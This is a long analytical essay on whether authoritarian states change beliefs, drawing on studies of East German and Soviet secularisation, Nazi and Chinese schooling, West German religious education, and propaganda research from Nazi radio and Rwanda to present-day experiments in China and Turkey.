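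Most families did more than go along with the ceremony. They also stopped praying at home, and parents stopped giving their children a religious upbringing because they didn't want to spoil the children's chances. The share of newborns who were baptised fell from 85.8 per cent in 1950 to 28.3 per cent by 1970.

After that the decline could continue without much pressure. Children who had grown up without religion had none to pass on when they became parents. In a 1992 survey, 32 per cent of East Germans born between 1941 and 1950 said they had never had a religion, compared with 77 per cent of those born between 1960 and 1970.

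The timing is the best evidence that the state caused East Germany's loss of religion. Before 1945 people left the churches at almost the same rate in the areas that became East and West Germany, and the rates diverged as soon as East Germany existed. The sociologist David Voas has proposed that western countries all lose their religion along the same path, over about two centuries, because each generation raises children slightly less religious than itself. His model correctly classifies 91 per cent of West Germans as religious, secular or in between, but only 68 per cent of East Germans if they are placed equally far along the path. Such a gradual process would not have cut confirmations by more than half in a few years. It also depends on each new generation being less religious than the last, whereas East Germans of all ages abandoned religion.

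Emigration explains little of the change. About 3.4 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and religious people had more reason to leave. But Stolz and colleagues calculate that even if every emigrant had been religious, emigration would have raised the share of people without a religion by only 1.7 percentage points, while the actual rise over those years was 17.6. They also find that church membership statistically accounts for more than 90 per cent of the gap in attendance between East and West. That figure is less informative than it seems, because people who don't belong to a church rarely attend one.

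East Germany was much less successful at producing committed atheists. *Young People on Their Way to Atheism in the German Democratic Republic* (Guigo-Patzelt, 2026) reports that researchers at a state institute, who surveyed people aged 14 to 25, saw atheism decline between the 1960s and 1990, both among young people as a whole and in individuals over time. Yet over the same decades, more and more children were growing up with no religion. Both trends could be real if many young East Germans had no religion but did not care enough about the question to call themselves atheists. Some may also have felt freer in later years to give answers the party disliked.

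East Germans did not return to church when the dictatorship ended. Departures peaked just after it fell, when members left mainly to avoid church tax. The Acton Institute's *The Most Godless Place on Earth* cites a later study in which more than 71 per cent of eastern Germans under 28 said they had never believed in God. The figure was almost the same for people aged 38 to 47, although the younger group were at most children when the Berlin Wall fell. The Jugendweihe has also survived, as The Aquila Report's *Eastern Germany* notes, even though no party now punishes families for refusing it.

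### Why the outcomes differed

Froese argues that Soviet atheism failed because it had little appeal. Propagandists presented the tractor as an argument against prayer, but peasants fixed crosses to their tractors and priests held thanksgiving services for them. The party described high-altitude flights as an assault on heaven, and when a crash killed one crew, some believers saw it as divine punishment. Many lecturers knew little about either religion or science. Scientists avoided the subject, and between 1957 and 1963 only three people defended doctoral dissertations on "scientific atheism", the official doctrine. The state forbade open debate about the doctrine's weaknesses, so nobody could fix them. After the Soviet collapse, only about 5 per cent of Russians were atheists.

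Froese's argument convincingly explains why so few Russians became atheists by conviction. It doesn't explain why East Germany turned out differently, because East Germans heard much the same doctrine. Guigo-Patzelt's book describes how scientific atheism arrived at Jena University from the Soviet Union in 1963. Confirmation had already collapsed by then, so the penalties had had much of their effect before the academic atheists started work. Froese's argument also leaves out the 61 per cent of Russians who had no religion in 1991. Both states were far more successful at removing religion than at replacing it with atheism.

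Religion did not return to East Germany partly because families had stopped passing it on, but Russian families had stopped passing on churchgoing too. Froese reproduces figures, based on people's memories of childhood, which suggest that by 1970 only 4 per cent of Russian parents went to church and that only half of those families took their children. In western Europe, children have generally attended at least as often as their parents. If upbringing were all that mattered, Russia should have stayed as secular as East Germany, since it had been under state atheism for about thirty years longer.

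Stolz and colleagues suggest that the East German party faced a weaker opponent because most East Germans were Protestant, and Protestants on average practise less than Catholics and identify less strongly with their religion. Evidence from traditionally Lutheran Estonia supports this. In 1957 the Soviet authorities there introduced the Summer Days of Youth, a secular rival to confirmation much like the Jugendweihe. Church confirmations fell from 10,000 that year to fewer than 500 in 1970. In 2015–16 only 44 per cent of Estonians said they believed in God, the second-lowest figure among the 18 countries Pew surveyed. But the lowest, 29 per cent, was in the Czech Republic, where the main church is Catholic, so a Protestant population isn't necessary for belief to be this low.

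The Czech Republic and Poland both have a Catholic tradition and both lived under communist rule, but Poland has remained much more religious. Historians trace Czech coolness towards the church to the seventeenth century, when the Habsburgs forced the country to become Catholic again and many Czechs came to see the church as a partner of foreign occupiers. By 2015–16, 72 per cent of Czechs had no religion. Most Poles consider being Catholic important to being "truly Polish", and much of the population kept its Catholic identity throughout the communist period. In 2015–16, 45 per cent of Polish Catholics still went to Mass every week, compared with 6 per cent of Orthodox Russians who attended services weekly. The Catholic share of Poland's population has declined somewhat since communism ended, which makes it harder to argue that the communist government was the main thing holding back or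 driving secularisation.

Russians could also treat their church as part of the nation, and once they were no longer Soviet citizens, calling themselves Orthodox was one way to express their identity. The East German churches did not offer a comparable national identity. Stolz and colleagues argue that Nazism had discredited German national identity so badly that the churches could not gain support from it. Having no religion may even have become part of local identity. Religion & Politics' *Eastern Germany* summarises an article in which the writer Peter Thompson describes an "East German folk atheism" that people in the region identify with, in contrast to the Catholic identity of western Germany.

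How states repressed religion may also have mattered. East German officials pushed the churches back step by step and avoided creating martyrs, while the Polish government's less consistent attacks provoked resistance. Froese thinks the brutality of Soviet repression made it hard for people to trust the doctrine behind it. An official report from 1939 even blamed many church closures on "enemies of the people" who wanted to turn the public against the government. But brutality can't be the main reason for the contrast with East Germany, because most Russians had lost their religion by 1991 despite it. The Nazis had also already put pressure on East German churches, which may have made them easier to defeat.

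With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate these influences cleanly. Guigo-Patzelt, in *Studies on atheism in the German Democratic Republic*, describes the main causes of the East German change as still disputed. But the link between church and nation fits the most cases, and it also fits the kind of religion that returned to Russia. An adult can take up a national identity very quickly, but people usually learn to worship as children, and most Russians had not. About 7 per cent of Russians attended a service every week in 2015–16, only slightly more than the roughly 4 per cent found in surveys between 1992 and 2012 of eastern Germans who were Protestant or had no religion.

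## Can schools instil an ideology that pupils keep?

The Soviet and East German governments taught atheism at school, but they also penalised believers, so their former pupils' lack of faith is weak evidence that the lessons worked. To isolate the effect of lessons, researchers need to compare people who were taught different things but whose lives were otherwise similar. Such cases are rare, and the most notorious example of school indoctrination only partly meets this condition.

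### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazi government worked racial ideology into the whole curriculum. Young Germans also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official teaching handbook were about race. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) examined whether any of this lasted, using questions about Jews from a national survey of Germans conducted in 1996 and 2006. Their sample was 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, from 264 towns and cities.

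The survey contained seven questions about Jews, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The strictest measure uses three of them: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money. Voigtländer and Voth classify respondents as "committed anti-Semites" if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to all three. About 4 per cent of the whole sample met this definition.

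About 10 per cent of Germans born in the 1930s met the study's definition of an anti-Semite, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. After allowing for education, sex and other characteristics, the gap was 5.8 percentage points. This probably exaggerates what the Nazis achieved, because many of the others were born long after the war and younger Germans are generally less anti-Semitic. Among people born before 1950, the gap was 3.9 points. Age alone doesn't explain that remaining gap, because people born in the 1920s were less likely to meet the definition than those born in the 1930s.

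Germans born in the 1920s spent more of their school years under the Nazis than those born in the 1930s, yet their share of committed anti-Semites is not unusually high. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because the keenest young Nazis died in the war. Many volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the SS's combat force, which had very high casualties. In towns with more anti-Semitic violence and agitation before and during the Nazi years, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to answer the survey. Among women born in that decade, the share of committed anti-Semites is raised, and both men and women in the cohort have worse attitudes to Jews on average. The researchers proposed their explanation after seeing the result, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but the women's answers are hard to explain otherwise.

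It is less certain that schools were responsible. The researchers counted radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in each town, and none of these predicted how much more anti-Semitic the local children of the Nazi years became. They conclude, partly by elimination, that schools and youth organisations mattered most. Every town had Nazi schools and a Hitler Youth, so they couldn't compare towns with and without them. Someone born in 1939 had barely started school when the regime fell. The same children also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, and many lost their fathers. It isn't obvious why these experiences would turn them against Jews in particular, but comparing birth years can't rule that out.

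Even in this cohort, about nine in ten people did not meet the strict definition of a committed anti-Semite, though milder prejudice was much more common. Averaged over all seven questions, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than other cohorts, whose mean was 3.15. Some respondents surely hid opinions that had become disgraceful. The survey also can't show how many people believed what they had learned in 1944 but later dropped it, whether because of the Allied denazification programme or just with time. Twelve years of unusually intense indoctrination had a detectable effect half a century later, but most people who grew up under it did not end up as fanatics.

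### What new textbooks changed in China

China's textbook reform allows a much cleaner test, because pupils who started high school one year apart in the same province studied different politics books. The new books taught that the government's authority rests on the rule of law. They encouraged political participation but called it orderly only under the Communist Party's leadership, and they taught that markets left alone produce waste, instability and inequality. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. Pupils had good reason to study the material, since the college entrance exam tested it.

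Cantoni and colleagues found that the new books moved Peking University students' attitudes to government, political institutions and the economy by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 15 per cent would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 56 per cent of it. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were more doubtful about letting ordinary people choose their leaders and more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made them more trusting.

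Of the students who would not otherwise have given the answer the government wanted, the books persuaded 8 per cent on the median question and more than 20 per cent on over a quarter of the questions.

The government also wanted a stronger national identity that included ethnic minorities, but the books had no statistically significant effect on this. It wanted students to care more about the environment too, but their attitudes moved slightly the other way. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted, and that the books contained little about the environment.

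The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets. They were not significantly more likely to vote, join political organisations or work with classmates from ethnic minorities. The youngest had had little chance to vote, because Beijing's last local election took place before they arrived. To guess at later behaviour, the researchers used a survey of the wider population, in which people who trusted local officials were less likely to join protests or refuse to pay taxes. If the same link held for the students, the new books, by raising their trust, would make them 15 to 20 per cent less likely to do either. But this assumes that trust itself prevents protest, and something else could explain the link. For example, a farmer may both distrust officials and protest because the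 county has seized his land.

The evidence suggests that students were not simply repeating answers they had learned for the exam. The researchers took most of their questions from existing social surveys, and no exam had asked pupils how far they trusted the police. Answers covered the whole scale, and 65 per cent of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. If students had been reciting, their answers should have clustered around a newly approved one, but the most common answer about local government stayed at 3, while the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. The effects were also not significantly different among students who disliked risk, who had more reason to give safe answers.

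This makes it unlikely that students treated the survey as an exam, but some may still have answered cautiously. A student who says 4 instead of 3 out of caution looks the same in the data as one whom the textbook has reassured. Caution is a less likely explanation for the finding on stocks and bonds, since people gain no political credit by not owning shares.

Peking University's students are also far from typical. They got in by mastering their textbooks, so ordinary pupils may have absorbed less. But the university has a reputation for liberal students who are critical of the government, and Cantoni and colleagues think that other young people may have been easier to persuade. Either could be right. Only 18.6 per cent of undergraduates answered the online survey, so the team later took a paper version round the dormitories and got 347 replies from students who had not taken part. The effects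 pointed in the same direction as before in 8 out of 12 categories. Chance alone would produce at least eight matches about one time in five, so the count is weak evidence by itself, but the effects on views of government and markets were also similar in size.

All of these students had left school within the previous four years and still lived under the government that wrote the books. The study is strong evidence that changing textbooks can shift what educated young people say they believe, but it can't show whether the new beliefs would outlast the party.

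### When religious education became optional in West Germany

Evidence on religious education covers a longer period after schooling. West Germany's 1949 constitution made religious education a regular school subject. By default, pupils attended Catholic or Protestant classes taught by church-certified teachers. Those who stayed until the end of high school had about 1,000 hours of religious education, roughly four times as much as physics. Parents could ask for an exemption but rarely did. After 1968, more and more older pupils in the cities opted out and enjoyed the free time, so the churches pushed for a compulsory alternative to make opting out less attractive. Between 1972 and 2004, eight states gave pupils a choice between religious education and a non-religious subject usually called ethics.

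*Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) combined surveys of up to 58,000 adults who had started school between 1950 and 2004. Like the Chinese textbook study, it used difference in differences, but compared German states instead of provinces. Those who had been allowed to choose ethics classes instead of religious education were 7 per cent of a standard deviation less religious as adults. They also prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to belong to a church.

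This estimate is an average over everyone who had the choice, including pupils who stayed in religious education. If a quarter of those with the choice switched to ethics and only they changed, the effect on them would be four times as large, or 28 per cent of a standard deviation. The reforms may also have changed the religious classes, which now had to compete for pupils, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of skipping those classes.

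Pupils' other values mostly did not change. Arold and colleagues found no effect on trust, volunteering, political leaning, voting or satisfaction with democracy. The ifo Institute's *Ethics Education Affects Religiosity, Gender Roles, and the Labor Market*, which summarises a 2022 version of the study, reports one exception. After the reforms, people were less inclined to think that couples need to marry or that men and women should have separate tasks, and they married slightly less often. Churches have firm teachings on these matters, so religious classes may well have covered them directly.

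Lessons in Colombian schools also had little effect on attitudes beyond the subject taught. After Colombia adopted a new constitution in 1991, high schools had to teach it. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) uses surveys from 2015 to 2021 to compare people young enough to take these courses with those who were too old. The courses had no significant effect on how often people attended religious services, and they moved political ideology by only about 0.04 points on a ten-point left-right scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. If a school course changes pupils' opinions at all, it seems to change their opinions about what it teaches, not their general outlook.

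The West German effect is also tiny compared with the loss of religion in East Germany, where the state changed the lessons and also put pressure on families. West German parents and parishes could carry on as before.

### More schooling under authoritarian governments

Political scientists have long found that educated people are, on average, less attracted to strong leaders. If authoritarian schools succeeded in teaching obedience, more time in them should have the opposite effect. Lindskog and Carelli (2024), in *Children of the State*, tested this with 19 reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling in 15 European countries. They compared people born just late enough to be affected with people slightly too old, and measured how far they agreed that children need to learn obedience and respect for authority, and that the country needs loyalty towards its leaders.

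The reforms kept pupils in school for about four extra months on average. Where the school system was democratic, support for autocratic leadership fell by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Under the six reforms in authoritarian systems, such as communist Poland and Franco's Spain, it rose by 0.09 points, but the rise was not statistically significant and the sample had only 2,542 people. Extra schooling under these governments therefore had no detectable liberalising effect. This is a weaker finding than the claim in the paper's subtitle that ideological education increases support for autocratic leadership.

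Even the democratic result looks too large. Lindskog and Carelli also analysed answers from 49,469 people in 29 countries. Where pupils had not studied an authoritarian curriculum, support was lower by the equivalent of about 0.14 points on the five-point scale for each step up a seven-step ladder of qualifications. Four months at school is unlikely to do almost as much as a whole step up in qualifications, so the reforms probably brought other changes too, or chance inflated the estimate.

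In the same data, among people who had studied an authoritarian curriculum, the more educated still supported autocratic leadership less, but the link was only a little over half as strong as among others. It was also weaker where a dictatorship had set ideological requirements for teachers. These are only correlations, since families influence both how long children study and what they believe. They do fit the evidence from Soviet emigrants of the 1980s, among whom the best educated were the most critical. A dictatorship that expands its schools to spread its doctrine also teaches people to read, compare and argue, and the doctrine may only partly offset the effect of those skills.

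Rulers may care more about what people do than about what they believe. In *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies*, Tetteh and Edgell (2024) compared 97 countries during their years of autocratic rule between 1950 and 2019. They tested whether a state's capacity to indoctrinate through schools, as measured by Neundorf and colleagues' index, was linked to expert ratings of demonstrations and strikes. Capacity had no significant link with mass mobilisation in general. But moving from the lowest capacity to the highest was associated with 23 per cent less intense mobilisation for democracy and almost twice as intense mobilisation for autocracy. The result for democracy is not statistically significant without Russia, but the result for autocracy does not depend on any single country.

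Schools could produce this pattern without persuading anyone. Tetteh and Edgell point out that people who don't believe the lessons may assume that everyone else does, and so expect few others to join a protest. They may also take heavy-handed propaganda as a sign that the state is strong enough to punish them. Tetteh and Edgell don't try to separate these explanations from persuasion, but some of their results bear on the question. If schools worked by persuading children who later joined rallies, a country's accumulated record of indoctrination should predict rallies better than the previous year's level, because last year's pupils are mostly still at school. The opposite is true of rallies for autocracy. Moving from the lowest to the highest accumulated record goes with a 35 per cent increase in these rallies, compared with 97 per cent for the previous year's level. One likely reason is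 that governments with firm control of their schools are also good at mobilising supporters.

### Why the same lessons worked better in some places

The Nazis taught much the same things everywhere in Germany, but with very uneven results. From the 1890s, parties with a purely anti-Jewish programme had run in national elections, and in some districts they won more than 40 per cent of the vote. Voigtländer and Voth calculated each place's average vote for these parties between 1890 and 1912, decades before Nazi schooling. They then estimated how much more common committed anti-Semites were among people born in the 1930s than among others from similar places:

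extra share (in percentage points) = 4.3 + 0.4 × earlier anti-Semitic vote (in per cent)

Growing up under the Nazis was therefore associated with an extra 4.3 points in places where these parties had won no votes, and an extra 8.3 points where they had won 10 per cent. The figure of 0.4 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, but the direction is clear. The lessons seem to have had some effect even where few people had voted for anti-Semites.

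Voigtländer and Voth attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever fits what they already believe. A simpler possibility is that children in those towns had nobody to contradict the teacher. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who recalled that children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few parents were. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, and both may be true. The towns with the most committed anti-Semites in the 1930s cohort also have more anti-Semitism among people born after 1945, and even after 1975, than their voting before 1914 would predict. Those younger people never attended a Nazi school, so they probably picked up anti-Semitism from parents or neighbours.

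Similarly, making religious education optional had an effect mostly in Catholic counties. Families and parishes there may have given the classes more support, but Catholic pupils may also just have been more religious to begin with, so their religiosity could fall further.

Schools have been credited above all with creating national identities. Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the classic account, describes how villagers with their own dialects and local loyalties came to think of themselves as French in the late nineteenth century. Weber attributed much of the change to schools, but also credited roads, railways and military service. All of these reached the villages in the same few decades, so it is very hard to tell how much schools contributed.

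Tetteh and Edgell cite Agustina Paglayan's finding that after a civil war in 1859, Chile's government expanded primary schooling in the rebel provinces to teach obedience. This is good evidence of what the government wanted, but not of what pupils learned. They also cite Yu Bai and Yanjun Li's study of Taiwan, which found that people who had spent longer under the authoritarian curriculum were more likely to support the former ruling party and to call themselves Chinese instead of Taiwanese.

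China's new textbooks did not significantly strengthen national identity, but the old textbooks, the media and most families had presumably already been teaching children that they were Chinese, so the new books had less to add. By contrast, many of Weber's villagers had been told little about France before they went to school. Tetteh and Edgell also cite a finding consistent with this explanation. Communist parties were more likely to keep power after the transition from communism in countries where communists had been the ones to introduce mass schooling. Schools can instil an ideology that has no local supporters yet, as long as the pupils' families have no strong rival to it.

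Most of these studies cover only people who were young at the time, so they can't show that the young are easier to change than adults. The Nazi case comes closest to a test. Germans born in the 1910s had mostly left school by 1933 and spent the next twelve years, as adults, under the same propaganda as younger Germans. Yet in later surveys they were less anti-Semitic than people who had grown up with it. The comparison is rough, because few were still alive in 1996 and the survivors may have been unusual. East Germans of all ages gave up religion, but they were dropping a belief that the state punished, whereas the Nazis wanted people to take up a hatred.

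## Does mass propaganda change minds or only behaviour?

Most adults have left school, so a government that wants to change them has to use newspapers, radio, television and the internet. Researchers disagree about what this propaganda achieves. The simpler view is that it persuades people. Some believe it when they hear that the leader has ended unemployment, or that a minority is plotting against the nation.

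The rival view is that much propaganda works without convincing anyone. In his signalling theory, the political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that a government that covers every street in slogans shows it has the money, staff and control to do so, and could presumably deal with protesters just as thoroughly. Citizens who find the slogans ridiculous still learn that resistance is dangerous, so they comply with the government even if they don't adopt the values it promotes.

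In *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter analyse nearly eight million newspaper articles from 59 countries and argue that rulers use propaganda to persuade readers or to display power, depending on their situation. A ruler who has to win elections, even unfair ones, needs some voters to believe him, so his newspapers must be fairly credible. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) summarises their argument and likens these newspapers to highly partisan ones in democracies. A ruler with total control can print absurdities, which remind readers how powerful he is. But newspaper articles mainly show what rulers are attempting. Researchers need evidence about readers to find out whether they believe the articles or merely obey.

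### Why an obvious mouthpiece should persuade very little

Anyone trying to persuade the public faces the problem that people discount what they hear when they distrust the source. A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a listener thinks that the government is good with probability p. The government controls the local radio station with probability c, and a controlled station always reports that the government is good. Otherwise the station tells the truth. After hearing praise, a listener who reasons correctly will believe that the government is good with probability

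p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

If 50 of 100 such countries have good governments (p = 0.5), listeners in those 50 all hear praise, because it is true. If governments control one station in five (c = 0.2), listeners in 10 of the 50 badly governed countries also hear praise. Praise is then correct in 50 cases out of 60, and a listener's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If governments control nine stations in ten (c = 0.9), listeners in 45 badly governed countries hear praise. It is then correct in 50 cases out of 95, and belief rises to 0.53. When everyone knows that the state runs the only station, praise does not change what listeners believe.

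A government can therefore gain a lot by hiding its control. If listeners think c is 0.2 when the state runs every station, they all hear praise and end up at 0.83, however bad the government is. *Propaganda by Proxy* reports that some African autocrats use this method. In surveys in four sub-Saharan countries, the vast majority of people under autocracies couldn't tell which private outlets belonged to allies of the regime. In field experiments, concealed ownership made opponents more likely to follow these outlets and to be persuaded by their coverage.

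Many people trust state media even though they know who runs them. Anton Shirikov's *Propaganda That Sells*, published in The Journal of Politics, describes an experiment in which more than 22,000 Russians took what looked like a quiz on spotting fake news. Shirikov randomly varied which outlet each story seemed to come from. Supporters of Vladimir Putin were more likely to believe a story, even a false one, with a state outlet's logo than with an independent outlet's. Most people agreed the state outlets were not independent or neutral, but most still thought their reporting was accurate.

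Shirikov calls this "affirmation propaganda", because it tells supporters what they already believe and like to hear. When he attributed critical stories to state outlets, Putin's supporters no longer trusted those outlets more than independent ones. The model partly explains this. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure that the government is good will be 91 per cent sure after hearing praise from a station the government almost certainly controls. The propaganda has hardly changed this person's mind, but it may keep them from listening to anyone who would change it.

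Some Russians may not have thought much about how the news is made. *Still Watching, Less Persuaded* describes an experiment in which 1,176 Russians analysed the reporting patterns of television channels. Doing so made state television's propaganda less persuasive, even to participants who studied only state television and had no other source to compare it with.

### German radio before and after 1933

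German radio changed its political line twice in four years, which created a natural experiment. Before 1929 the stations avoided politics. Then the democratic Weimar government introduced pro-government political programmes and kept the Nazis off the air almost entirely. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he took over the stations and spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

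Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used the location and power of transmitters to estimate how well people in more than 900 districts could receive radio broadcasts. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. The Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote in September 1930, and would have won an estimated 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933 radio helped them instead. They won 43.9 per cent, and would have won an estimated 41.0 per cent if broadcasts had stopped in January.

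Engineers had put the transmitters in or near big cities, where people voted differently anyway, so Adena and colleagues controlled for population, distance from a large city and earlier votes. They also found that in the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical, reception had no significant effect on the Nazi vote.

The 1930 result is good evidence of persuasion, because the Weimar government was not threatening to punish people who voted for the Nazis. The March 1933 result is harder to interpret, because the new government had arrested Communist leaders and its supporters were attacking opponents' meetings. The broadcasts may have won votes partly by showing who was now in charge. In either case the opinions involved can't have been very deep, because five weeks of Nazi broadcasts reversed the effect of more than three years of pro-Weimar broadcasts, which had held down the Nazi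 vote.

Elections no longer measured support for the regime once Germany was a dictatorship, so the researchers looked at what people did to Jews. They counted deportations before 1942, which often began when neighbours denounced someone, and readers' letters to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Exposure to Nazi radio increased both. The effect was strongest in towns where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death in 1348–50, or had voted for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. But in towns with a sizeable Jewish community and no history of anti-Semitism, the broadcasts reduced both.

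Adena and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that listeners responded to the message itself. If the radio had only informed people that they could denounce Jews without being punished, those who didn't want to would have ignored it, not denounced fewer Jews than before. This is a good argument that the propaganda put some people off. It's weaker evidence that the propaganda made anyone hate Jews more, because people in the anti-Semitic towns may have hated them already and needed only permission to act on it.

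Such a reversal can happen because listeners also judge a government by what it chooses to broadcast. Someone who knows and likes their Jewish neighbours may hear that Jews are conspiring against Germany and conclude that the government is lying about other things too. The simple model of source discounting leaves this out, so in that model praise from a distrusted station may fail to raise anyone's opinion but can never lower it.

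### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station that Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Rwanda's hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in others, practically at random, and Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this variation in *Propaganda and Conflict* to measure the station's effect. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted, which was 77,000 for organised violence, mostly in militias, and 432,000 for less organised attacks.

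Participation in the genocide rose by 12 to 13 per cent for each standard deviation of extra RTLM radio coverage. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. Most of RTLM's influence on the militias was indirect, as its broadcasts brought in about 6,000 members in the villages that could hear them and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that this happened because the station won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited people face to face in nearby villages.

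These figures show that radio can change behaviour, but not that it changed what people believed. RTLM called the Tutsi cockroaches and accused them of conspiracy. It also made clear that the new government wanted Hutus to kill Tutsi and would not punish anyone for killing them or taking their property. Someone who already hated the Tutsi, or who just wanted to loot, could have joined in after learning this without changing any of their values.

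The estimate also uses good reception as a stand-in for listening, which some researchers doubt is adequate. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) discusses the argument of Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, that the broadcasts mattered only in "a broader context of violence". Yanagizawa-Drott's method can't refute this, because every village he compared was in a country where the government was already organising a genocide. He estimates that about nine in ten participants would have taken part without the station.

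### Experiments with real propaganda

Experiments are a better test of the two accounts because they can measure opinions and willingness to act separately. Researchers typically show real propaganda to one random group and something neutral to another, then ask both the same questions. In China, Huang found that heavy-handed messages worsened people's opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest. The signalling theory predicts this combination, and persuasion can't explain it. *Propaganda as Protest Prevention* reports a similar split in another Chinese experiment. When the authorities described environmental protesters in negative terms, respondents thought no worse of the protests, but their willingness to protest changed.

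*The Effects of Government Propaganda in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* studies Turkey, where elections are unfair but the opposition can still win. In late 2022, 2,312 people watched either a three-minute government video about the nation's strength and unity or a slideshow of nature. The video made opponents of President Erdoğan angrier and more anxious, and reduced their stated willingness to join an anti-government protest by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 41st percentile. The president's supporters felt a stronger sense of belonging to society after watching it, as did many opponents, perhaps because they shared the video's patriotism.

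The researchers ran a second experiment with 3,974 people in April and May 2023, during a heated election campaign, and added another video. The videos again made opponents angry and anxious, but neither significantly reduced their willingness to protest. The researchers suggest that opponents were less easily deterred once they could see others mobilising. If so, a display of power may work badly when a ruler most needs it. Opponents whom the videos had angered were more willing to protest.

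Some opponents may have hidden their willingness to protest instead of losing it. In the first experiment, half of those who saw the government's video thought the government was running the survey, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw the slideshow. But the results were broadly similar for people who suspected the government and people who didn't. The researchers also used a list experiment and found no sign that respondents were hiding their readiness to protest. However, they ran it only in 2023, when the deterrent effect had already faded, which makes the finding less reassuring.

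In Venezuela, images of government strength reduced willingness to protest by 0.13 standard deviations. In the United States, they backfired among the government's opponents, according to The Loop's *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, which summarises the experiments in all three countries. Americans had less reason to fear punishment for protesting, so the signalling theory would predict little deterrence there. Yang and Zhu's *Twisted tongue* points to a different weakness in China, where heavy-handed slogans can legitimise resistance to local authorities. Villagers can quote the central government's own words against an official who ignores them.

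Less crude propaganda does seem to persuade. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made short videos that closely resembled Chinese state television news. Viewers moved towards the policy positions in the videos, and the effect was still there up to 48 hours later. Unlike the effect of Nazi radio, it did not depend on viewers' earlier leanings, perhaps because few of them had strong feelings about the policies, whereas Germans in the 1930s already had views about Jews.

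Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China nationalist videos that had already been popular online, many of them about foreign violations of Chinese sovereignty. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports that the videos increased hostility to foreign countries, an effect still measurable five to seven days later. The videos did not change how people rated the government's performance or how willing they were to protest. School lessons have a similarly narrow effect, mostly changing opinions about what they teach.

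Because single experiments disagree, researchers have begun to pool their results. Much of the evidence comes from China, and the first meta-analysis combined 36 studies of Chinese propaganda. A broader reanalysis, *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, presented in April 2026, found that propaganda improves people's ratings of a regime's performance and shifts their views on policy. The effects were similar across a wide range of audiences and countries. These findings make it hard to argue that people under dictatorships see through everything they are told, and they suggest that Mattingly and Yao's experiment, in which propaganda did not improve ratings of the government, was not typical.

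Effects could be similar everywhere and still be small. *Mass media, propaganda, and social influence* reviews a wider set of studies of media influence and finds generally small effects. It also warns of publication bias, in which studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. A meta-analysis of a biased selection of experiments will exaggerate the average effect.

### Opinions about a government and deeper values

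Nearly all of these studies measure opinions about a government, a policy or a foreign country, or ask what people would do. Such opinions can change while values stay the same. A viewer who comes to support a new dam after watching the news may only have learned that it will provide cheap electricity, which she already wanted. In the model of source discounting, too, listeners revise their estimate of whether the government is good without changing their idea of what a good government is.

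To detect deeper change, researchers would need to ask people what they value, for example whether loyalty to the nation matters more than honesty, and ask again years later. The experiments on nationalism come closest, but a week of extra hostility to foreigners is far from a new set of values. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, reviews the research on propaganda and censorship and concludes that their long-term effects on public opinion are still unknown.

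Short experiments could also miss a large effect that built up over decades. *Framing Foreign Aid* reports that Chinese state media's usual arguments for foreign aid had no average effect on respondents. But support for aid was already high, and people had probably heard the arguments many times. Shen and Huang (2026), in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid*, trace 80 years of official media coverage linking aid to national benefit, international status and moral responsibility. Everyone in the comparison group had already been exposed to this coverage, so the experiment could measure only the effect of hearing the arguments again. It can't show whether the earlier exposure created the support or whether Chinese people would have favoured aid anyway.

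Experiments also usually make people watch something they might have avoided at home. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Shen, 2025) reports six survey experiments, which found that propaganda affects people differently when they choose it than when they have no choice.

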